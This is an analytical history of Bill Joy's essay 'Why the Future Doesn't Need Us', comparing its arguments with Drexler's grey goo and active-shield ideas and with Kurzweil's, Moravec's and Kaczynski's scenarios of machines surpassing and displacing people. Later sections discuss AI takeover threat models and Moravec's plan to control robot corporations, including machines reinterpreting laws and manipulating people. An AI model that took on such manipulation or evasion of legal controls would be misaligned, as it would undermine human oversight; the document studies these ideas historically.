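# Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and the spread of nanotechnology-era risk arguments

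## Drexler, Kurzweil and Bill Joy before the essay

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could end the human species. He argued that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, and that a small group or even one person could misuse them. He called for relinquishment, meaning that technologists should stop developing the most dangerous of these technologies and limit the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

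Little in Joy's essay was new when it appeared in 2000. The engineer Eric Drexler had made the nanotechnology argument in a popular book in 1986. The argument about superhuman machines, which would do all or nearly all intellectual work better than people, came mainly from two 1999 books, one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the other by the roboticist Hans Moravec. A fairly small circle of enthusiasts had been discussing both ideas for a decade or more. Joy was well known in the computer industry, and the historical question is how much his reputation helped the arguments, especially the one about machines, reach technologists outside that circle.

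### Assemblers and grey goo

Drexler begins *Engines of Creation* (1986) by observing that coal and diamond differ in how their atoms are arranged, as do diseased and healthy tissue. Industry has always handled atoms in bulk; even a transistor of the 1980s held trillions of them. Drexler proposed placing atoms a few at a time, and called this nanotechnology. Most people now use that word for a branch of materials science, so his version is called molecular nanotechnology.

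Drexler based his case that it could work on living cells. A ribosome, the structure that makes proteins, is already a programmable machine of molecular size that reads instructions off a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order given. Drexler expected biochemists to learn first how to design proteins that fold predictably, then to use those proteins as tools for building machines out of tougher materials such as metal, ceramic or diamond. Some of these machines would be assemblers, which would hold a workpiece, bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and bond it there, repeatedly, under the control of a molecular computer. He wrote that people could use assemblers to build almost anything that natural law permits. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, quotes his statement that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist. He thought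 all this would arrive within ten to fifty years.

An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and taking a thousand seconds to copy itself. The number of replicators would double thirty-six times in ten hours, so one would become 2^36, or about 68 billion. In less than a day the copies would weigh a ton, and in less than two they would outweigh the Earth, though the chemicals would run out long before then. Drexler used this calculation in that chapter to explain how assemblers could make goods cheaply and in quantity.

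The eleventh chapter of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* considers replicators that could live outside a controlled environment, on sunlight and common materials. They would compete with plants and animals, and might win, since their designers could use better parts than evolution had available. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People who followed the subject called this the gray goo problem (grey goo in British spelling). The name emphasizes that the winning replicators might have little value and be no more interesting than crabgrass.

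Drexler, who had put grey goo into print, thought engineers could prevent an accidental release without much trouble. They could keep replicators behind walls or in space, fit them with counters that stop them after a set number of copies, or make them depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. Theft and deliberate abuse worried him more, because a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a defence against it, much as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He eventually proposed an active shield, a standing system of molecular machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. By 1990, a decade before Joy's essay, he had come to think the accident unlikely in any case. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, quotes him comparing a replicator built for a vat of special fluid to a car, which could not accidentally gain the ability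 to refuel itself from tree sap.

### Thinking machines in the same book

*Engines of Creation* also covers artificial intelligence, the subject of its fifth chapter. The eleventh chapter opens by naming both thinking machines and assemblers as threats to life on Earth.

Drexler separated technical AI, which designs things, from social AI, which deals with human minds and could pass for a person in conversation. He expected technical AI to matter more to the race for new technology. His main example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that revised its own rules of thumb. It designed fleets for a naval war game, and with Lenat culling the results each morning, it won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Drexler was less sure of AI than of assemblers, because he thought writing a truly intelligent program would need new science, which put it "beyond firm projection". But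 he also thought molecular machines could map a brain cell by cell, and engineers could then copy its wiring into faster hardware without understanding how the brain thinks. Molecular nanotechnology would then lead to thinking machines even if programmers failed to write an intelligent program.

Drexler describes the danger in only a few paragraphs. He writes that AI systems working together could out-think whole societies and, depending on their goals, might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people. He adds that AI systems able to build better AI systems would bring "an explosion of capability". The statistician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom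 (2005) traces the idea from Good to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

Drexler wrote at greater length about governments. States have always needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. He argued that a state with assemblers and capable AI would need nobody, and that an oppressive one could discard its population. This differs from the fear of runaway machines because the machines would be doing exactly what their owners want.

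Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research and Drexler's mentor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the book's foreword and called the thinking "technically sound". The home-computer magazine Compute! (1987) cited Minsky's backing when it assured readers that Drexler was no mystic on the fringes of science. Minsky was also an adviser to Drexler's institute, according to the published text of his talk *Virtual Molecular Reality* (1995). Moravec reviewed the book in Technology Review (1986), the year it came out. The sources Joy later drew on were therefore already connected, so their appearance together in his essay does not amount to independent agreement.

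### Who already knew

Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986 to prepare society for molecular nanotechnology. About 150 invited people attended its first conference in October 1989, and the institute's history of the event, *1989*, lists IBM, Bell Labs, DuPont and the University of Tokyo among their employers. Attendance had doubled to about 300 by the November 1998 meeting, according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), with more than 120 people from university or government laboratories and roughly 40 from corporate research groups. The committed core was much smaller. Vetter (1994) reported just over 70 Senior Associates at an October 1994 gathering.

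Not everyone who attended the 1998 meeting believed in Drexler's ideas. MIT Technology Review described two camps that barely engaged with each other. One was Drexler's followers, who included computer scientists, technology buffs and believers in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and the other was working chemists and physicists. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, said that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew. Keiper records that Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told a congressional subcommittee in 1999 that Drexler's nanotechnology would "always remain a fantasy". But Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox and a Foresight director, said that people in his own field were very comfortable with assemblers, because "you can do it on a computer". This matters for judging Joy's effect, because his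 profession was the one most at ease with Drexler's premises, while the people best placed to check the chemistry mostly rejected them.

Outsiders had also had chances to hear the argument. The New York Times reviewed the book in August 1986, and the popular science magazine Omni brought grey goo to a mass readership that November. Foresight's newsletter circulated on Usenet, an early internet discussion system, where a moderator reposted *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) the following spring. *My Visit to the Foresight Institute* (2006) describes two file drawers in the institute's archive filled with press clippings on Drexler, Foresight and nanotechnology. The clippings start in 1986, but the visit came six years after Joy's essay, so an unknown share of them may be a result of the essay.

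Foresight was part of a wider futurist subculture that included the extropians and the transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Max More and T. O. Morrow launched the magazine Extropy in 1988 with a print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, and an e-mail list followed in 1991. Bostrom, who took part, thinks the list probably mattered more than the conferences. A 1993 issue of Extropy included Moravec on "Pigs in cyberspace", Hal Finney on electronic cash and J. Storrs Hall on nanocomputers. Newspaper readers saw the group as a curiosity, and a cover story in The Observer (1995) dwelt on its members' handshakes and adopted names.

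Some people in the circle already thought self-improving computers mattered more than nanotechnology. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen and later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, wrote to a man who had praised nanotechnology in an interview with Fortune magazine. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) told him he had missed something bigger: once computers matched human researchers, they would speed up their own improvement, and human history would end in less than thirty years. Yudkowsky wrote as an enthusiast, and cheerfully admitted that his summary of the argument was "totally implausible". He also complained that members of the extropians' list had talked about contacting the man but none had done so. One teenager is weak evidence about a whole movement, but the episode is consistent with a circle whose members talked mostly to each other.

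Two books published in 1999, neither written as a warning, brought the machine argument to general readers. Kurzweil, known for his reading machines for the blind and music synthesizers, extrapolated from the exponential growth of computing power in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected machines to match and then surpass human intelligence in the first decades of the new century, and thought people would gradually merge with them. Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in *Robot* that successive generations of robots would reach human ability around 2040, take over all work and eventually surpass their makers. He regarded these robots as humanity's descendants.

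### Joy and Wired

Joy, born in 1954, made his reputation as a graduate student at Berkeley in the late 1970s. He led the work on Berkeley Unix, a version of the Unix operating system that spread through universities and ran much of the early internet, and he wrote vi, a text editor that programmers still use. In 1982 he helped found Sun Microsystems, where he helped develop the company's processors, its file-sharing software and the Java programming language. He also co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology.

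Joy's career made the essay news. John Markoff (2000), in The New York Times, called him an "unlikely prophet" and noted that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Fortune had run a cheerful cover article by Joy, "Digital Wonders", in its 6 March issue, a week before Wired's April issue went on sale. Danny Hillis, who had founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, told Markoff that very few technologists tried to look at the whole picture, and that most who did tended to be optimistic.

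Joy was less of an outsider to the subject than this suggests. He spoke at the first Foresight conference in 1989, as Sun's vice president for research and development. He asked the room what people could do with a trillion processors and, according to the Foresight Institute, admitted he had trouble imagining it. Ten years later, the web page for *The Seventh Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology* (1999) profiled Sun alongside Zyvex, a start-up trying to build an assembler, and the microscope maker JEOL, most likely because all three were sponsors. Joy's conversion is therefore poor evidence that the arguments had reached someone new, and the response of his readers is a better place to look for it.

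Wired supplied many of them. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe had founded it in San Francisco in 1993 as a glossy monthly about digital technology and the people building businesses and a culture on it. It sold several hundred thousand copies an issue, many to people who worked in computing, and its usual tone was exuberant. It also had ties to the subculture, having profiled the extropians in 1994. In June 1999 one of its editors, Alex Heard, wrote to their mailing list for help with an issue on futurism. He wanted to know about life extension, personal flying machines and head transplants, and "when the heck are we getting them?" (quoted in a list member's reply, Lorrey 1999). A call to stop research stood out in such a magazine. But some of its subscribers had known about grey goo for years, so a letter from a Wired reader does not by itself show that the argument had spread.

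### Reach, agreement and use

Three questions apply to every kind of evidence about the essay's effect. The question of reach is whether technologists, especially those outside the futurist subculture, heard the argument. The question of agreement is whether they accepted it, and which part, since a person can believe that machines will surpass people and still think relinquishment is hopeless. The question of use is whether they acted on it, by changing their research, drafting a law or teaching a course, or at least credited the essay with starting their concern.

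Joy's own history shows that a person can know a risk argument for years without being alarmed by it. He had encountered Drexler's ideas by 1989, but in the essay he dated his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. A survey of the audience at the first Foresight conference would have counted him as someone who knew the argument and went on building computers. The arguments about the essay's two main threats can also spread separately, since a newspaper that reported the grey goo but left out the robots spread only Drexler's argument and not Moravec's.

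## The text compared with Drexler: self-replicating machines and the call to stop

Joy read *Engines of Creation* twice, more than ten years apart, and only the second reading alarmed him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that the book made him feel calm in the mid-1980s. If Drexler's age of abundance was coming anyway, he did not have to stay up all night solving so many problems himself. He liked describing nanotechnology to people who had not heard of it, and then he would ask them, as homework, to use it to create a vampire and, for extra credit, an antidote.

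Joy writes that he was also "acutely aware" of the dangers, and cites his talk at the 1989 Foresight conference, where he told the audience that scientists could not simply do science and ignore the ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He moved to Colorado and turned to internet software, including what became Java. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of the part called "Dangers and Hopes".

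Joy might have remembered more of Drexler's discussion of the dangers if he had been acutely aware of them. He had probably known about them in a general way and stopped thinking about them once the physicists told him the machines were far off. His opinion of the danger seems to have changed with his opinion of the timetable, and what Hasslacher told him was about circuits and had nothing directly to do with replicators.

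### The passages Joy used

Joy quotes Drexler at length only on grey goo. He includes the passage in which artificial "plants" and "bacteria" crowd out real ones, and Drexler's warning that certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers must not happen. Joy adds that this outcome "could stem from a simple laboratory accident".

That emphasis was ten years out of date. In an afterword dated 1990, Drexler singles out the page with the warning as misleading and writes that the enormous problem is abuse. Joy may never have seen the afterword, if he reread his old copy. The correction weakens his warning about a laboratory accident more than the essay as a whole, since he worried at least as much about people who would release self-replicating machines on purpose.

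Later in the same chapter, Drexler gives a second warning in almost the same words. The threat from governments, he writes, makes it "perfectly clear" that the rest of the world cannot afford to let an oppressive state take the lead. Joy leaves out this warning, which was one of Drexler's main reasons for thinking that the democracies should not stop.

Joy also uses *Unbounding the Future*, a later book that Drexler co-wrote, but only for its promises, such as cheap solar power, a cure for the common cold and the return of extinct species. He does not discuss the book's chapter on risk, which is online as the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*. Drexler and his co-authors argue there that nanotechnology will bring better control over production, and that better control usually means greater safety, so long as people stay vigilant.

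### The replication arithmetic

Joy quotes the grey goo passage without the calculation that makes its speeds seem possible, which comes from an earlier chapter.

In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, Drexler estimates that a replicator, including its arms, tape readers and a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumes a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, it would take a thousand seconds to copy itself. Since every copy also makes copies, one replicator becomes 2^(*t*/1000) after *t* seconds. Ten hours allows 36 doublings, which produce 68,719,476,736 replicators, so Drexler's figure of "over 68 billion" is correct.

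His figures for weight are also correct. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so the swarm would weigh 1.4 milligrams after ten hours, about as much as a couple of grains of sugar. It would pass a metric ton after 66 doublings, or a little over eighteen hours, and outweigh the Earth after 138, or just over thirty-eight hours.

All this assumes that the bottle never runs out of chemicals. A replicator loose in a field would have to find its own materials, break them down and power itself, and each would add to the thousand seconds per copy. If a copy took a day, the same 138 doublings would take four and a half months, which leaves much more time to respond. Robert Freitas made a first attempt at estimating such limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*.

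Joy gave Drexler's result without the bottle of chemicals or the copying time, so his readers could not check it. Popular writers had been leaving out these conditions for years. In 1987, *Compute!* gave the figure of 68 billion but described the replicators as copying themselves from "air or mud".

### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy's main argument, which covers all three GNR technologies, is roughly that a bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a molecular machine could copy itself. He argues that making one would take knowledge but not rare materials or large facilities, so a small group or even one person could do it. He expects defences to fail or to be as dangerous as the thing they defended against, and concludes that relinquishment is the only realistic choice.

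Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to distinguish it from twentieth-century weapons. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes.

Joy had spent twenty-five years working on computer networks, where a message that keeps copying itself can take down a machine or a whole network. He feared the same thing in the physical world. Others had long shared this fear. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists writers in every decade from the 1910s onward who worried that self-copying machines might get out of control or displace living things. But nanotechnology need not produce machines that copy themselves freely. Drexler proposed "limited assemblers", with built-in limits on copying that nobody could change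 without special tools. He argued that somebody would have to choose to build a dangerous replicator. Joy can reply that among millions of people somebody will, which is why the claim that knowledge alone is enough matters so much to him.

That claim is most convincing for genetics, because organisms already replicate and need no exotic materials. Joy particularly feared a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist releases a disease to avenge his murdered family. Genetic engineering was also the only one of the three technologies that was already a large industry in 2000. By Joy's figures, more than half the world's soybeans then carried genes from other forms of life. Drexler's book is mainly about assemblers and AI, so the emphasis on engineered disease is Joy's addition, and it is arguably the part of his argument that needs the fewest assumptions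 about future inventions.

For nanotechnology, the claim is weak until somebody has built an assembler. Drexler expected an organization effectively controlled by one or more governments to build the first one. He thought its builders could delay imitators, but only for a time, by destroying or hiding the records of how they made it. He shared Joy's worry about what would happen after that, and asked how anyone could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough. Drexler mentions the hacker in one sentence and writes mostly about governments. Joy's essay is mainly about the lone attacker, and hardly mentions the oppressive state outside the passage it quotes from Kaczynski.

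Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent, and Kurzweil's view that humanity has "a better than even chance of making it through", but he gives no probability of his own. Neither figure is specific to nanotechnology, so they help little in judging how dangerous assemblers would be.

### From molecular circuits to assemblers

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years because he expected molecular electronics to mature quickly and become enormously profitable within the decade. He thought those profits would draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology.

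But a molecular circuit and an assembler are different machines. In a molecular circuit, single molecules do the switching that transistors do now. An assembler needs an arm that can put reactive molecules in place with almost no mistakes. Researchers could become very good at making the circuits, perhaps by getting molecules to arrange themselves in a liquid, without learning how to build the arm. Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organization, noted after a conversation with Drexler that much of the work now called nanotechnology has little to do with his idea, so money for "all nanotechnologies" would not necessarily pay for work on the arm either.

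The link between the two fields was not new either. Drexler was already following molecular electronics in 1985, when he wrote the first afterword to *Engines*, which mentions experiments at the US Naval Research Laboratory and a Japanese fund of about $30 million. His own proposed route to the assembler was protein design, and in 1990 he could cite a success, a protein that William DeGrado's group at DuPont had designed from scratch in 1988. Joy mentions none of this work, although it would have supported his forecast better than the circuits did.

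The twenty years Joy gave for building a molecular assembler ended in 2020 without one, so the physicists who told him around 1990 that the technology would not work anytime soon were right. Drexler had allowed ten to fifty years from 1986, a range that runs to 2036. In a separate overview, Open Philanthropy reports that researchers do not agree on whether this kind of manufacturing is feasible. It also reports that universities give the subject little explicit attention, though possible stepping stones such as DNA nanotechnology are active fields.

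Hasslacher's news sent Joy back to Drexler, but it supported Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts much better than Drexler's, because better circuits can make computers faster without an assembler. Joy had expected Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement in computer chips, to run into physical limits around 2010. He now thought molecular electronics could keep it going for another thirty years and make computers a million times as powerful by 2030, which is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months.

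### The active shield

Joy calls some of Drexler's safeguards naive but discusses only one, the active shield. Drexler compared it to the white blood cells of an immune system and proposed developing it through competition. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would test threats and defences against each other in sealed, thumb-sized laboratories. Each laboratory would have a work space no wider than a human hair and a charge that would burn everything inside if anyone tampered with it. The most promising shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space.

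He thought this was possible because defence has a decent record. Molecular machinery in living cells has held off viruses for a billion years, despite many failures. Defenders also have the advantage of home ground, where they can stockpile resources and prepare positions. The leading power would have a head start too, if it could build automated engineers that did a million years of human design work in one year.

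Joy replied that the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. He compared it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned defence against Soviet missiles, and quoted Arthur C. Clarke, who thought a local defence might let through only a few percent of the missiles but called the idea of a national umbrella nonsense.

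A leak in a defence is worse against replicators than against missiles, at least if the defence strikes only once. A strike that destroys 99 percent of a swarm sets it back by fewer than seven doublings. If each doubling takes a thousand seconds, the swarm recovers in less than two hours. A standing defence has a better chance, because the swarm shrinks if the defence destroys more than half of the replicators in each doubling period. Drexler therefore wanted a permanent system, but Joy's objection is serious because such a system could go wrong at any time.

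Drexler had seen part of this problem. He lists whether a given shield would be "safe and secure" among the questions society will have to settle, and admits that shields may seem impossible to trust if people hear of them without his proposals for checking technical claims in public. The book's glossary defines a shield partly by its limits on offensive use. The missile comparison also has a precedent in *Engines*, where Drexler complains that the space defences then under discussion could double as weapons and describes an alternative that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side had launched them.

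All this deals with an owner who turns the shield on an enemy. A shield that attacks the wrong thing by mistake is closer to Joy's fear, and Drexler relied on redundancy to prevent that. His example is a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to repair. He says the bridge would last about ten years with six cables and more than ten million years with ten. (The standard calculation gives about 24 years and about 30 billion, so his estimates were too low.) But the calculation holds only if the cables fail independently. Drexler acknowledges this and adds that a dozen spare parts do no good if they share a fatal design error. A shield that mistakes soil bacteria for an enemy would have that kind of error in every unit. He proposed using several different designs and testing them thoroughly. This would reduce the risk, but nobody could say by how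 much for a machine that did not exist.

So Joy identified a real gap, but his claim that "nothing could prevent" it is much stronger than anything he shows. He also says that shields against robots and engineered organisms would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves, but his only support for this is the difficulties he has already described. He doesn't discuss what may be the weakest point in Drexler's plan, which is that the million years of design depend on AI engineers far faster than people. Joy feared such machines at least as much as grey goo. Drexler's circle did not give up on shields, and the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of a later book, is subtitled "Multipolar Active Shields".

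### The case for stopping

If shields are hopeless, somebody has to prevent the replicators from being built. "Dangers and Hopes", the part of *Engines* that Joy says he reread, includes a chapter on whether to stop the research. Drexler decides against stopping it, after considering and rejecting personal restraint, local laws, a verifiable worldwide ban and even military conquest.

Drexler argued that a researcher who gives up the work leaves it to others, and that a country that bans it gives the lead to another country, quite possibly a more repressive one. He found a worldwide ban more promising but saw two obstacles. Negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military or economic benefits. Inspectors would also have to look for microscopic machines and intangible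 software anywhere in the world. Stopping the work by conquest would leave a single power that had to watch everyone, including itself, forever. Drexler predicted that simple suppression would "seduce many minds", but he wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold back particular threats until defences were ready.

Joy never mentions this chapter, but he is frank about some of the same difficulties. He writes that GNR technologies do not divide clearly into military and commercial uses. Verifying that people had relinquished them would, he says, require a system like the one for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale and in cyberspace as well as in laboratories. People would have to give up some privacy, and companies some of their secrets. He adds that verification is hard in proportion to how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Given Drexler's point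 about small steps, verification seems very hard.

Joy's argument for the danger also weakens the case for his remedy. If knowledge alone lets one person cause mass destruction, inspectors have to find that one person. Joy could answer that this is a reason to stop early, before anyone has the knowledge, and he does write that ideas "can't be put back in a box". But then he has to say which research to stop while it still looks harmless, and he does not name any. In a footnote he considers an analysis of nanotechnology by David Forrest and concludes that it leaves only government regulation to protect people, which he calls "not a comforting thought". His own plan would need far more government than that. Later critics had different complaints. In *Don't Count Society Out*, for example, Brown and Duguid (2001) found "tunnel vision" in most technological prophecy.

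Joy did have one good reason to reopen the question. Drexler wrote during the Cold War, and much of his chapter is about how the Soviet Union would react. By 2000 the Soviet Union was gone, and Joy saw a chance to avoid an arms race because no "implacable enemy" was creating pressure to move quickly. This weakens Drexler's argument about who would take the lead, but not his argument about inspection, since small machines are just as hard to find in peacetime.

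Joy cites arms control as evidence that people can give up a dangerous technology, above all the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. In his account, these weapons take enormous effort to create, but rogue nations or terrorists could then easily copy them, so a country that develops them adds to the threats against itself. The same reasoning applies well to self-replicating machines, and it is the essay's best argument for the leading country to stop first. Drexler would have answered that other countries would develop the machines anyway. The disagreement is largely about how much the leading country's work speeds up the others, and neither man offers an estimate.

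The example is weaker evidence that giving things up works. Joy cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a success, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme. Governments also gave up much less than Joy was asking for. They renounced a class of weapon while microbiology research continued, whereas Joy wanted to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

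Joy treats the atomic bomb mainly as a warning. Physicists began the Manhattan Project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributes this largely to momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. The physicists went ahead with the test even though a calculation had put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control to the United Nations, which never adopted it, and within ten years both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. Joy concludes that the time to stop a project is before it gains momentum. The same history would support Drexler's argument just as well, since it shows that agreeing to stop is hard even when the materials are rare and the factories are large.

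Joy also added a call for scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, modelled on the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle on dangerous work even at high personal cost. He cited Hans Bethe, a senior physicist from the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Drexler had relied instead on institutions such as "fact forums", where experts would argue technical disputes under rules like those of a court, and a public hypertext system that attached criticism to the claim it answered. Joy took up neither proposal. He was still working to make software more reliable, but he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that reliable software made the world more dangerous, and that he could now imagine such a day.

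## The text compared with Kurzweil and Moravec: machines that surpass people

Joy's fear of intelligent machines began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil were both speaking at Telecosm, a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder. Joy was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument he and Searle had started on a panel. Kurzweil said technology would improve faster and faster, and people would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious.

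Joy had heard such talk before and had always thought of it as science fiction. By his own account, he took it seriously this time because it came from Kurzweil, whom he respected and who had a record of inventing things that worked. Kurzweil also gave him part of the then unpublished *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers. Joy's reputation might lead his readers to take the idea seriously, as Kurzweil's had led him to. But Joy was unusually well prepared, having known Drexler's ideas for more than a decade.

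Joy never answers Searle, but most of his argument does not depend on whether machines can be conscious. A machine that feels nothing could still take over people's work or make decisions that nobody can follow. Consciousness matters more to Kurzweil's promise that people could become nearly immortal by "downloading" their minds into machines. Joy doubts that a downloaded person would still be the same person, or even human, and he writes that the robots would in no sense be our children. He and Moravec expected much the same machines, but here they disagree about what would count as a good outcome.

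### The passage by Kaczynski

A long quotation from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, troubled Joy more than anything else in Kurzweil's book. Kaczynski was a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over seventeen years. The New York Times and The Washington Post had published the manifesto under duress in 1995. Kurzweil did not name the author until the page after the quotation. Joy began handing the book to friends and watching them find out who had written the passage, and in *Wired* he also gave readers the quotation before the name. One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning".

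Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people. People might then let the machines make their own decisions. He expects this to happen gradually, as people let machines decide more and more because the results were better, without anyone deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. Society would meanwhile grow more complicated, until no human could make the decisions that kept it running. By then people would depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

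If people kept control instead, Kaczynski thought a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everybody else. A humane one might lower the birth rate until most of humanity died out, and a kindly one might keep people as something like domestic animals, with wholesome hobbies and "treatment" for anyone dissatisfied. Drexler had made a similar argument about governments in 1986, in the part of *Engines of Creation* that Joy reread.

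Kaczynski's argument about dependence works without a hostile machine, a programming error or a sudden breakthrough, as long as each decision to hand control to machines seems sensible at the time. But he assumes that the machines exist, and he says nobody can guess what they would do once they were in charge. He concludes that people would be at the mercy of the machines, not that they would die out. Joy therefore needed Kurzweil's work to make such machines seem likely, and Moravec's to make human extinction seem a possible result.

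Joy treats the passage as an example of unintended consequences, and compares it with antibiotics that bred resistant bacteria and DDT that bred resistant mosquitoes. The comparison is loose, because Kaczynski's machines take over by working well, which is not how bacteria become resistant. Joy does not return to dependence or the elite later in the essay.

### Robots and marsupials

Joy found an argument in Moravec's *Robot* for how robots could drive people extinct. Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America, which was once an island continent with pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the Panama isthmus rose, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems arrived from the north. Moravec writes that they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected superior robots to do the same to people in a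 completely free market.

Moravec's robots could displace people through market competition, without attacking anybody. Robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up their prices. Suppose a field feeds one family, but a robot company can earn ten times the value of that food by covering the field with solar panels. The company can outbid the family for that field and every other like it. People whose work was worth less than a robot's would have little money to bid, and eventually could not afford to live.

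The marsupials did better than Moravec implies, since about a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas. Unlike people, the marsupials also had no property or laws, and they had not built their competitors. Moravec recognizes this difference in the passage Joy quotes, adding that governments could tax the robot industries and keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Joy includes this and still calls the passage "a textbook dystopia".

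Joy leaves out most of Moravec's plan for controlling the robots. He mentions laws decreeing that they be "nice", and gives Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics in a footnote. In February 1999 Bostrom quoted more of Moravec's book in an e-mail exchange with Yudkowsky. Moravec wanted the law to require that robots be "securely nice in the first place", and thought this was possible because their makers would choose every detail of their motivation.

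Moravec had worked out a version of this plan several years earlier in *The Age of Robots* (1993), which imagined companies run entirely by machines. Very powerful modules would plan a company's actions. Much simpler modules would set its goals, and legislators would write an elaborate version of Asimov's laws into these. Such companies would have no desire to cheat, but Moravec expected them to find "creative interpretations of the laws", so the laws would need a period of tuning. Because an accident or human malice might still produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals, the laws would make other companies suppress it, by force if necessary. They would also split up any company that grew too large. People would live on a pension paid from taxes on the robots, and the starting age would gradually fall towards birth. Anyone who wanted to become a superintelligent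 robot would have to give up their legal standing as a human being and leave Earth.

This plan depends on human voters, who would set the taxes and the laws. But Moravec also expected the companies to study human psychology in order to sell things, and to manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". He did not explain why they would manipulate people as customers but not as voters. Joy had good reason to be unimpressed, but he did not give his readers enough of the plan to judge it.

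Some of those readers may have known more about Moravec's plan than Joy told them. Elon University's collection of old predictions records a 1995 interview in *Wired* itself, in which Moravec said that crafting the machines and the corporate laws that control them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1994) had also presented the plan to the futurist subculture, in the proceedings of the first Extropy Institute conference.

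### A million times as powerful by 2030

Joy had helped design three microprocessor architectures, so he was well placed to judge forecasts about hardware. He expected computing power to grow a millionfold by 2030, which required it to double every eighteen months for thirty years. He thought this would be "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

Joy's forecast that computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030 depended heavily on how fast their power doubled. At one doubling every two years, the rate Moravec assumed in 1993, they would be only about 33,000 times as powerful by 2030 and would not reach a million until 2040. That was also Moravec's date for robots as intelligent as people, which he repeated in *Rise of the Robots*, an article in Scientific American in December 1999. Joy's forecast also depended on molecular electronics. Without it, he had expected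 progress to stop around 2010, after a gain of about a hundredfold, so molecular electronics had to supply the remaining factor of ten thousand.

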